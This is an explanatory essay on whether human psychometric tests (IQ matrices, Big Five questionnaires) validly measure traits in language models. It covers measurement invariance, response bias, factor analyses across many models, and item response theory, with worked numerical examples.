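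A model's score on a matrix test would measure fluid reasoning only if models have that attribute and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. A strong correlation with every other reasoning test would not be enough. This standard is hard to meet even for tests of people. If Horn was right that g is only a statistical abstraction, then no IQ test is a valid measure of g, however well it predicts grades, because an abstraction doesn't cause anyone to answer correctly.

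Establishing that an attribute exists can take decades. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the example of working memory. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that it was different from short-term memory, and it took many experiments over the following 25 years to show that the two are connected but distinct. Psychologists can't retrain a person from birth with a different vocabulary to test a theory. Researchers who study models have an advantage because they can change a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see whether the scores change as the theory predicts.

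### The "ontological error"

Sühr and colleagues adopt the causal definition and use it to argue against giving models human tests at all. They call reading a model's score on such a test as a measurement of the human trait an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what exists. Their paper, first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026, deals mainly with personality questionnaires but also covers intelligence tests and school exams.

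The argument starts from the fact that test makers calibrate a test to a population. The Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that measures five personality traits, was designed for English-speaking adults. Its developers kept items whose answers varied together in the expected way in samples of such people. Similarly, nobody would give the SAT, which American teenagers take for college admission, to small children and trust the result. This premise is hard to dispute, and the British MoCA results illustrate it. But it only shows that a test needs new checks before someone uses it on a new population. Psychologists routinely do such checks when they translate a test.

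The authors then point out that a language model doesn't belong to the human population, so the relations between items and traits may not hold for it. They tested this on GPT-4 with the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people and about 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 470 answers came from different people, who differ in open-mindedness, whereas the 100 came from a single model and differed mainly because the software draws its words at random. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, open-mindedness might not explain much of the variation either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. Better evidence has to come from proper tests of measurement invariance, which holds when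 test takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.

A further premise is that a construct may not transfer even if the test items behave similarly in humans and models. Psychologists derived the Big Five from differences in how people think, feel and behave, and human bodies and societies shape those differences. A trait such as anxiety may have no counterpart in a language model, and models may differ from each other in ways that human psychology has no names for. The premise is plausible for anxiety but less obviously true of reasoning, which many psychologists define without mentioning bodies or feelings.

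Finally, Sühr and colleagues argue that typical studies couldn't have refuted the claim that a model has a personality, because scores either close to or far from human averages would have seemed to confirm it. Researchers could have taken scores far from the averages as evidence of an unusual personality. Close scores can come from a model that gives the same answer to every item. Human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, and many questionnaires include reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A model that answers "agree strongly" to everything gets a 5 on a normal item and a 1 on a reversed one, which averages 3, within the range of human averages.

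Ability tests are better in this respect, because a model can fail them. A model that always chose the same option on Lott's puzzles would get an IQ score of around 64, not 136. But even then, someone who claims that the tests measure the same trait in models as in humans can avoid refutation. They could attribute models' poor results on matrices shown as pictures to weak vision, and their good results on matrices written in words to reasoning. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which results would count against it.

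### What the argument establishes

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the phrase "ontological error" suggests. An ontological error would be attributing to models a trait they don't have. But Sühr and colleagues say that nobody can prove models lack personality, and they object to interpreting models' scores like human scores only where researchers haven't revalidated the test for models. Their objection is that evidence is missing, which doesn't show that a test is invalid. The HeiQ might measure reasoning in language models well even if nobody has checked.

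Cronbach and Meehl require evidence that a test is valid, at least for practical use. Until that evidence exists, a score can suggest ideas for further study but can't justify a final decision. By that rule, journalists shouldn't report that GPT-5.6 has the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 136, and critics shouldn't report that it doesn't.

Sühr and colleagues open their paper with an analogy that makes interpreting an AI's test scores as we would a person's seem more absurd than their argument warrants. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead. The analogy correctly shows that an instrument can return a number whatever it is attached to. It fits the dementia study almost exactly, since a low MoCA score doesn't show that a chatbot is ill.

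But the analogy works because we already know that robot arms have no hearts, whereas it is disputed whether language models reason. If a doctor put the monitor on a patient whose artificial heart pumps in regular beats, the reading would be meaningful even though the heart is a machine, because a pulse depends on the pumping.

A defender of IQ tests for models can say the same about intelligence. The HeiQ defines fluid reasoning as finding rules in novel situations without relying on prior knowledge. That definition describes what the ability does without specifying what kind of system has it, so a brain and a computer could both have it, much as the sun and a gas both have a temperature. This also explains why someone might dismiss the dementia result and still take the IQ seriously. Impairment implies a loss from an earlier or normal level of health, which a chatbot never had, but a program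 could solve novel problems.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes: it removes the objection that models can't have the trait in principle.

It doesn't show that any particular model has the trait. Physicists could extend temperature to the sun because they had a theory of heat that applies to all matter, and psychologists have no comparable theory of reasoning. The definition also includes the condition "without relying on prior knowledge", which is hard to verify for a model because its training data may have included the test questions. Even a shared trait may need different instruments, just as measuring the sun's temperature requires something other than a mercury thermometer. So even if Sühr and colleagues are wrong about construct mismatch, they could still be right that models need their own tests.

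### IntelliBench and training compute

Tests made for AI systems can have the same problem. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that even human experts find hard. Its makers say it measures general artificial intelligence, citing as evidence that models with high scores on other benchmarks also do well on it.

IntelliBench's correlation with other benchmarks is evidence that it measures intelligence only if those benchmarks do. If they don't, a high correlation counts against it. All the benchmarks might instead reflect training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, which grows with model size and the amount of training data.

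Differences in training compute alone could produce a correlation between benchmarks that looks like good evidence for a shared ability. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with training compute and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as the correlation between the HeiQ and Raven's test in people.

Compute and intelligence could both explain a model's scores, though, because more training may make a model more intelligent, and its intelligence may then raise its scores. Children's raw scores on intelligence tests rise with age, but that doesn't show that the tests measure only age, because children of the same age also score differently. Cronbach and Meehl note that test makers first chose items partly because older children did better on them, but that an item correlating at 0.95 with age in a primary school would be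 suspect.

We can run the same check on models. If the two benchmarks actually correlated at 0.90, the correlation among models with equal compute would be (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Something other than compute would then be affecting both scores. It could be intelligence or better training data, so the correlation alone wouldn't show that IntelliBench measures intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues argue that using a word like "intelligence" for AI requires strong correlations with indicators of the corresponding human trait, not just correlations among AI benchmarks. The result would then make sense within the network of relationships that psychologists have established for people. But parts of that network have no obvious equivalent for a model. For example, HeiQ scores correlate with school-leaving grades, which language models don't have. None of the three accounts gives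 a number for how much of the network must carry over before the trait counts as the same.

### Ranking without measuring

Many AI researchers could reply that they don't need to measure a trait. According to Sühr and colleagues, Moritz Hardt (2025) argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they let researchers try any method that improves the score. For this purpose, a benchmark only has to rank models reliably, and there is good evidence that some do. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known collections of labelled images, the models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same.

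Sühr and colleagues agree that this is valuable, but they set two limits on it. The rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, so they can't show how a model compares with people, who learned from something else. The accuracy figures themselves are also unreliable, and an IQ score needs more than a ranking because it measures distance from the human average.

A ranking can also depend on an arbitrary mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and another gets 80% and 95%, the first scores higher on the two subjects combined, 84% to 82%, although it leads by only 10 points in law and trails by 45 in chemistry. The ranking correctly shows which model answered more of these questions, but no theory of intelligence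 justifies counting law almost six times as much as chemistry.

### How often researchers check

Studies that give psychological tests to models have seldom supplied evidence that the tests are valid for them. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) proposed seven requirements for such studies and applied them to a sample of 25. They found that suitable methods for testing reliability and construct validity were lacking. Nobody knew how much exposure to test material during training had affected the results, and many of the studies could not be reproduced. Löhn and colleagues concluded that researchers should redefine psychological constructs for language models instead of borrowing them from human psychology.

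Benchmarks made for AI systems also have problems with construct validity. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and, as Reynolds reports, documented these weaknesses and recommended ways for developers to avoid them. This complicates the advice in the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper, because replacing a human test with an AI-specific one doesn't by itself ensure that the score measures what its name suggests. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that basic questions are still open. Researchers haven't agreed whether one model corresponds to a person or to a population, and many of the roughly 4,500 models on a public leaderboard derive from a handful of originals, so they are hardly independent members of a sample.

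## Measurement invariance and the tests of it on questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues object that researchers give human tests to models without checking that the tests work in the same way for both. Psychologists have a standard check of this kind, which they use when they translate a questionnaire or give a test to a new age group. The property they look for is measurement invariance. Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues write his definition as

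F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the latent variable, g is the group a test taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. In words, people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting any given score, whatever their group. A maths test with long English word problems may break this rule, because a recent immigrant could score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at maths.

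Groups can have different average scores on an invariant test. If one group really is better at maths, it should score higher.

Nobody can observe ξ, so nobody can find a person and a model with equal ability and compare their scores directly. Psychologists instead collect answers from many test takers in each group, fit a statistical model to each set of answers, and compare the parameters. The usual choice is a linear model:

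X = α + λξ + ε.

The intercept α is the expected score of a test taker whose trait level ξ is 0. The loading λ is the number of points that each additional unit of the trait adds, and ε is noise. Each item on a test has its own α and λ.

### One score, three possible abilities

Suppose a test has α = 10 and λ = 3 for people, and ξ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among them. Ignoring noise, a person who scores 16 has ξ = (16 − 10) / 3 = 2, which is two standard deviations above the mean, or about the 98th percentile.

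Now a language model also scores 16. If α and λ are the same for models, it has the same ability as the person. But perhaps the model saw many of the questions during training, and would get 15 points with only average ability. Then α = 15, and ξ = (16 − 15) / 3, or about 0.33, which is the 63rd percentile. Or perhaps the questions are pictures that the model often misreads, so better reasoning adds few points to its score. If α = 10 and λ = 1, then ξ = 6, which about one person in a billion would reach.

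So a score of 16 could come from a slightly above-average reasoner or from one better than almost anyone alive. Giving the model the same test again doesn't help, because it will score about 16 again. To estimate α and λ for models, a researcher needs answers from many models and must examine how the items vary together.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps, and each step permits more comparisons.

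Configural invariance means that the items form the same number of factors in both groups and that the same items belong to each factor. A factor is a latent variable that researchers infer from items whose answers vary together. A questionnaire whose items form five factors in people but only two in models fails this test. Even if a questionnaire passes, researchers can't yet use it to compare scores between the groups.

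Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If λ is 3 in both groups, two models that score 16 and 19 differ by one unit of the trait, just as two people with those scores do. According to *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of AI advice on saving water and energy, researchers can also compare how strongly the trait relates to other variables. They still can't compare a model's score with a person's, because α might be 15 for models and 10 for people.

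Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts too. Equal levels of the trait then produce equal scores on average, so researchers can compare the groups' averages on the trait. An IQ for a language model needs at least scalar invariance, because an IQ places the model on a scale made from people's scores.

Strict invariance also requires equal amounts of noise in each group. This matters when a test has a cut-off. Suppose a person and a model have the same ability and both average 16, but the person's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's have one of 3. If the cut-off is 18, the person passes about 2% of the time and the model about 25%. In the linear model with normally distributed noise, strict invariance is equivalent to Meredith's definition.

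The usual method for testing these levels is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and fits that structure to both groups, first with separate parameters and then with some of them forced to be equal. If the fit hardly gets worse, this supports invariance. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers commonly want at least 0.95. Under the rule used in the nudge study, the CFI may change by no more than 0.01 when parameters are forced to be equal.

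This only makes sense if the structure fits each group reasonably well to begin with. Most attempts with language models have ended there.

### IQ gains between generations

IQ tests can fail these checks even among people. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) compared generations to investigate the Flynn effect, the long-term rise in raw scores, and found that the tests were not invariant between them. So a rise in the abilities that the tests measure can't fully explain the effect.

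Some intercepts in the linear model may have changed between generations. For example, if schools and magazines made a certain kind of puzzle familiar, later generations would do better on it at the same level of ability. Both old and new cohorts are human and took tests designed for people, so it would be strange to require evidence of invariance between them but assume it between people and GPT-5.6.

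### What counts as one test taker

Factor analysis needs many test takers who differ from each other. In human studies, each person is one test taker, but researchers studying language models can define a test taker in several ways, and their choice affects what the analysis can show.

Researchers can treat each of many runs of a single model as a test taker, as Sühr and colleagues did with GPT-4. But variation around one model's usual answers needn't resemble the variation between people. For example, experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Speed and accuracy therefore correlate positively between people and negatively within a person.

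Researchers can produce more variation by changing the prompt. For example, they can give the model a persona, which is a short description of a person for it to imitate. But the answers then show how the model portrays people. If the persona loves parties and hates being alone, the answers will seem extraverted, whatever the model is like without the persona.

Treating each model as one test taker is the closest parallel to human testing. It also fits how people use the scores, since Tracking AI ranks models, not runs or personas. But related models aren't independent members of a sample. Suppose a sample has 244 models in families of about five, and scores within a family correlate at 0.5. By a standard formula for clustered samples, an average from those models would be only as precise as one from about 81 independent models (244 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

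The difficulty of defining a representative sample of AI systems is a problem for testing measurement invariance, as it is for establishing norms. Sühr and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that specialised models, such as those for writing code, might form separate classes within the population of models. They say that if nobody can define a representative sample, the field will need methods that don't depend on one.

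### Early tests with personas and repeated runs

An earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models are now very old, but the study shows how a questionnaire can seem to work when it doesn't.

A person who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with the reverse-keyed item "I am introverted", but the models often agreed with both. To measure this agree bias, the researchers reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so that a high score always meant more of the trait, and subtracted the average of these items from the average of the others. On a five-point scale, the largest possible bias is 4.

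Among about a million people who took a 50-item questionnaire online, the average bias was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5 points, far outside the usual human range. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then gave the models the BFI-2, a 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory, with 100 personas. In people, the items separate into five groups that match the five traits, but they did not do so in any model's answers. The table compares Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency, with the fit of two factor structures. One divides each trait into three narrower parts (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy level), and the other covers all five traits at once. The models could see their earlier answers.

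| Test takers | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one trait with three parts | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The questionnaire's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was higher for Llama 2 than for people, but Llama 2's answers fitted the intended factor structure very badly. Alpha rises with the correlations between items, whatever causes them, so a high alpha doesn't show that the items form the right factors.

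The human figures aren't good either. The 0.71 is well below 0.95, though it comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. When researchers added a factor for people's tendency to agree, human answers to the BFI-2 reached an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit. With that factor added, the software couldn't find a solution for the models' answers.

Sühr and colleagues concluded that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and these models, but they never ran the multi-group test, because no model's answers fitted well enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) more cautiously treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that even configural invariance may fail, but not as a formal test.

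In a second study, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used repeated runs instead of personas. They gave two questionnaires to 365 British adults, and about 400 times to each of three GPT models at varying temperatures. One, the HEXACO-60, measures six personality traits, including honesty-humility. The other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

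GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the predicted structure had a mediocre fit in people (a CFI of 0.75). For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations greater than 1, and for GPT-4 the software found no solution. When the researchers looked for factors without specifying a structure in advance, the largest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the wording of the items seems to have mattered more than their subject.

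Comparing only average scores would have missed this. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to have higher honesty-humility scores (a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people). Peereboom and colleagues argue that this makes a worrying interpretation of the cruelty score implausible.

That argument is weaker than their factor analysis. They suggest that a model's traits should correlate as they do in people, even if the model is more like an individual than a population. But correlations within an individual can differ from those between individuals, as with typing speed and accuracy. Their claim that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual is stronger.

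### Response bias across 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (June 2026) avoid this problem by comparing many models with each other. They gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They treated each model as one test taker and presented each item in a new conversation, with random token sampling turned off.

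The researchers separate two causes of an answer, the trait and a response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Their model of an answer is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for normal items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. A higher trait therefore raises the answers to normal items and lowers the answers to reversed ones, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

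On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a woman with an anxiety level of 4 and no bias toward agreeing answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A language model with an anxiety level of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. If the questionnaire has only items like the first, the two get the same score, and the model seems as anxious as the woman. If it has both kinds, half the difference between the answers shows how far the anxiety level is from the midpoint, which is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 for the woman and (4 − 4) / 2 = 0 for the model.

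The same logic applies to a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on normal items will score low on reversed items, so average scores on the two kinds of item will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people who had taken a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the 56 models.

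The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations for models stayed positive when these five were excluded.

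This also explains how models can have high internal consistency. Models that lean towards agreement give high answers to all the items that aren't reversed, and models that lean towards disagreement give low ones, so the items correlate across models as if a trait connected them. Meyer and colleagues calculated the average correlation between items for 29 scales and tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, it averaged 0.61 among models. For a ten-item scale, that gives an alpha of (10 × 0.61) / (1 + 9 × 0.61), or 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

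On scales with about equal numbers of normal and reversed items, the consistency disappeared. The average correlation between items fell to around zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, models were less consistent when a larger share of the items was reversed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). The pattern held when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options or let models see earlier items. It also held for tasks in which models chose between gambles, so the problem isn't limited to questions about the self.

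It is less clear how well the result describes the most capable models. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The ten proprietary models are too few for a separate analysis, so the figure of 81–90% mostly describes smaller open models.

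Bias can account for a high share of the variance either because the bias is large or because the models differ little in the trait. A bias with a variance of 0.1 accounts for 20% of the total if the trait's variance is 0.4, but 83% if the trait's variance is only 0.02. A questionnaire could therefore fail to tell models apart partly because they are so similar. Published personality profiles of models would still be misleading in that case, but the questionnaire might still be able to detect a larger difference.

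### The Big Five in 244 models

The largest of these studies, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), points to both problems. The researchers first assessed the items of five Big Five questionnaires and judged that the original human items were unsuitable for language models, but that items adapted for models could be suitable. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

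Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. The five factors didn't appear either, because four of the traits correlated so strongly (at 0.92 or more) that they were effectively one. An outgoing person may well be disorganised or anxious, but among these models, a score on one of the four traits was almost enough to predict the other three. This amounts to a failure of configural invariance, which requires the same factor structure in both groups, because the questionnaire has five dimensions in people and about two in the models.

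Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction training moved scores towards traits that people consider desirable, which may partly explain why the factors merged. If some models present themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and calm than others do, scores on those traits will rise and fall together across models.

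Balanced keying deals with a model's tendency to agree with items, but not with its tendency to give desirable answers. A model that favours desirable answers will agree that it is reliable and disagree that it is careless, as a conscientious person would. In the analysis by Meyer and colleagues, such answers count as conscientiousness. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models shift their answers towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they see more items and the prompt looks more like a test, and that the shift was larger in more capable models.

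### Formal tests with digital twins

Formal invariance tests between people and models exist for one special case, in which models simulate specific people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people, such as their demographics and earlier survey answers, and had them answer a Big Five questionnaire as those people would. Because each "twin" corresponds to a person, the two samples match and the twins vary enough for analysis.

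The researchers treated the items as a network, linking items whose answers varied together, and compared people's networks with those of their AI twins. The results at the configural level were better than in the earlier studies. In the first of two experiments, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected clusters however much information it had about each person. Other models did so only with some kinds of information, and Qwen 3.5 Plus with just one.

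No comparison reached metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, and these were often stronger in the twins, probably because models make people too consistent. A man who likes parties may still hate speaking up in meetings, but a model simulating him as an extravert may have him enjoy both. If an item's loading λ is 3 for people and 4 for their twins, a six-point difference in scores means two units of the trait between people but only 1.5 between twins. The twins' scores therefore exaggerate how much people differ.

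Zhang and Ma tested whether models can stand in for people in surveys. Even full invariance would not have shown that the models have personalities of their own, just as an actor can play an anxious man convincingly without being anxious.

### Whether the questionnaire is at fault

One objection to these studies, made in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) for models that simulate people, is that invariance is too strict a standard because human data often fail it. The paper cites many studies of human populations in which researchers struggled to get adequate fit or invariance, and calls the use of such tests to judge models "both trivial and irrelevant". The studies above give this some support. The human samples of both Sühr and Peereboom poorly fit at least one structure, and the human answers in Zhang and Ma's second experiment didn't separate cleanly into the Big Five.

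There is a similar dispute about surveys of values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an index of "emancipative values" by the political scientist Christian Welzel. Sokolov found that the index isn't invariant across countries, except for its questions about reproductive choice. Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement. He and his colleagues argue that when a group's answers cluster near one end of a scale, the reduced variation lowers correlations and loadings even if the items mean the same thing to that group. They prefer to judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. Defenders of invariance testing answer that those relations are hard to interpret unless the scores are comparable.

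Welzel's argument applies well to language models, which developers train to be helpful and polite. If nearly every model strongly agrees that it is considerate, that item can't correlate with anything. But the argument doesn't explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, because low variation would weaken the negative correlation between normal and reversed items, not produce a strong positive one.

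The failures are also less severe for people than for models. For people, the BFI-2 came close to an acceptable fit once researchers allowed for the tendency to agree with statements, while for models the software found no solution. A test that fits a population slightly badly can still be useful there, but that isn't much reassurance about models, for which four of the BFI-2's five traits merge.

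Another reply is that the failures are real but come from the items. "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a program without a body or free time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* also cites work by Xie and colleagues in which major models refused to answer about 30% of the items on standard human scales, and translating an item changed scores by 5–20%. If the items are the problem, better ones might reveal stable traits. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) offers some evidence for this. For conversational agents, a short form of the BFI-2 had low reliability and no interpretable factors, while a questionnaire made for artificial personality had interpretable factors. However, the sample was small, and the short form had only two items for each narrower trait, which makes factor analysis difficult for any group.

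Questionnaires do seem to measure something stable in models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests give profiles that are specific to each model, although it is harder to recognise a model from its answers in another language. This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but it isn't evidence of personality, because Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable within models too. A model that always leans towards "agree" will have a recognisable profile for that reason alone.

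Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the questionnaires are unsuitable or the models have no stable traits to measure. In either case, a model's score doesn't mean what a person's score means, so the two can't be compared. The answer does affect what to do next, because replacing bad items would help only if the models have stable traits.

### Partial invariance

Researchers can still use a test when a few items fail invariance. Under partial invariance, most items have the same intercept (α) and loading (λ) in both groups, and researchers let the others differ. Suppose a person and a language model have equal ability, and four of five subtests work the same way for both, but leaked answers give the language model five extra points on the fifth. The language model's total is then five points too high. A statistical model that gives the fifth subtest a separate intercept for language models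 removes this error.

This works only if the researcher can tell which items to trust. If answers had leaked for four of the five subtests and helped equally on each, a researcher who chose the simplest fit would treat those four as sound and the fifth as unusually hard for models. With Zhang and Ma's twins, more than half the items had different loadings, so there was no clear majority of sound items.

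An advantage that affects every item can go unnoticed altogether. Imagine that putting matrix puzzles into words helps a model as much as c extra units of ability would. Each item's intercept then rises from α to α + λc, and the expected score is

(α + λc) + λξ = α + λ(ξ + c).

The right-hand side is the expected score of a test taker whose ability is higher by c and who had no help. No analysis of the scores can distinguish this test taker from one who had help. The test would appear invariant, and the researcher would attribute to the model's ability a higher score that came from the format. Comparing a model with a person requires invariance, but passing a statistical test of invariance is not enough. The researcher also has to vary the format and rule out leaked questions.

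### Ability tests

IQ tests don't necessarily fail in the same way as the questionnaires, because a model can't earn a high score on a matrix test just by preferring one answer option. But high internal consistency isn't enough to validate an ability test either, since differences in how well models read images could produce it.

There is much less evidence on abilities, and factor analyses tend to cover only models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, analysed the results of 156 models on ten common AI benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. It had no human group, so it can't show whether the benchmarks would have the same loadings or intercepts in people. None of the comparisons between people and models above used an ability battery, so they neither support nor refute an IQ reported for a model.

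Researchers could test measurement invariance between people and AI models directly. The HeiQ has answers from 683 people. A researcher could give the same 48 picture puzzles to a few hundred AI models from as many families as possible, and fit the same statistical model to both groups. The researcher would have to drop any puzzle that every AI model solved, because an item without variation has no correlations. With the strongest AI models, few puzzles might remain. For items scored right or wrong, difficulty plays the role of the intercept, so the researcher would look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability.

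## Whether the same questions are hard for people and for models

Suppose again that a student and a language model each solve 38 of the 48 HeiQ puzzles. Most of the student's ten mistakes will probably be on puzzles that combine three rules, because people find those harder, but the model's mistakes could be on any of the puzzles. If the model solved every three-rule puzzle and failed ten that nearly all students get right, the equal totals would be poor evidence of equal ability. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure how hard each question is for people and for models, which they can do with item response theory (IRT).

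### The three-parameter equation

IRT models give the probability P that a particular test taker answers a particular item correctly. The three-parameter version is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If nobody can guess the answer (c = 0), a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. Psychometricians call the units of this scale logits.

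The discrimination a controls how fast the chance of success rises with ability. A person one logit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. The guessing parameter c is the chance of success for someone whose ability is far below the item's difficulty. With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25, and a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty (θ = b) succeeds 62.5% of the time. The Rasch model, which Pallentin and colleagues used for the HeiQ, gives every item the same a and sets c to 0.

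A simpler measure of difficulty is the share of people who get an item wrong, but it depends on who takes the test. Suppose an item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. Someone with θ = −1 solves it 27% of the time and someone with θ = 1 solves it 73% of the time, so it looks hard in a weak class and easy in a strong one. Each IRT analysis sets its own zero point, but once the researcher aligns the two scales, an analysis of either class can recover b = 0, because the classes cover different parts of the same curve. In this sense, item parameters don't depend on the sample.

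In an item response model, an item's difficulty, b, doesn't depend on who takes the test. Real items have this property only where the model fits, which requires one curve to describe all test-takers. If chatbots and students follow different curves on an item, the item has no single difficulty, and a researcher who knows b for students can't assume the same value for chatbots. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that even among people, the same item can have different difficulties for different school grades.

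### Equal totals from different items

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. It can go unnoticed, as in a two-item test where every test taker has ability θ = 0 and both items have discrimination a = 1 and guessing parameter c = 0. For people, both items have difficulty b = 0, but for models the first has b = −2 and the second has b = +2.

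| Test taker with θ = 0 | Chance on item 1 | Chance on item 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Model | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

The expected totals are equal only because the test has one item of each kind. Suppose a longer test has eight items like the first and two like the second. People with θ = 0 would still average 5 out of 10, but the model would average 7.3. A person would need a θ of about 1 to do that well, which is an IQ of 115 if θ has a standard deviation of 1 among people. With two items like the first and eight like the second, the same model would average 2.7 and get an IQ of 85, even though both tests could work well for people.

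Differential item functioning (DIF) is common in tests of people. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) found large DIF between men and women on eight items of a well-known physics test, two of which favoured women. Graziotin et al. (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, give the example of testing European programmers outside the UK on code that uses imperial units. They add that DIF doesn't prove an item is biased, so researchers should look for the cause before discarding it.

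*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) tests for uniform DIF, in which an item's curve shifts by the same amount at every level of ability. It measures the shift as the difference between the two groups' values of b, which is two logits in each direction in the two-item example. With non-uniform DIF, the shift varies with ability, and an item might favour chatbots among weak test takers and students among strong ones.

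### How well the difficulties agree

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared how hard test questions were for people and for 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 549 questions on reading, US history and economics from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave the correct option with the share of people who chose it. They adjusted the models' confidence to match the human answers as closely as possible, so their results are a best case.

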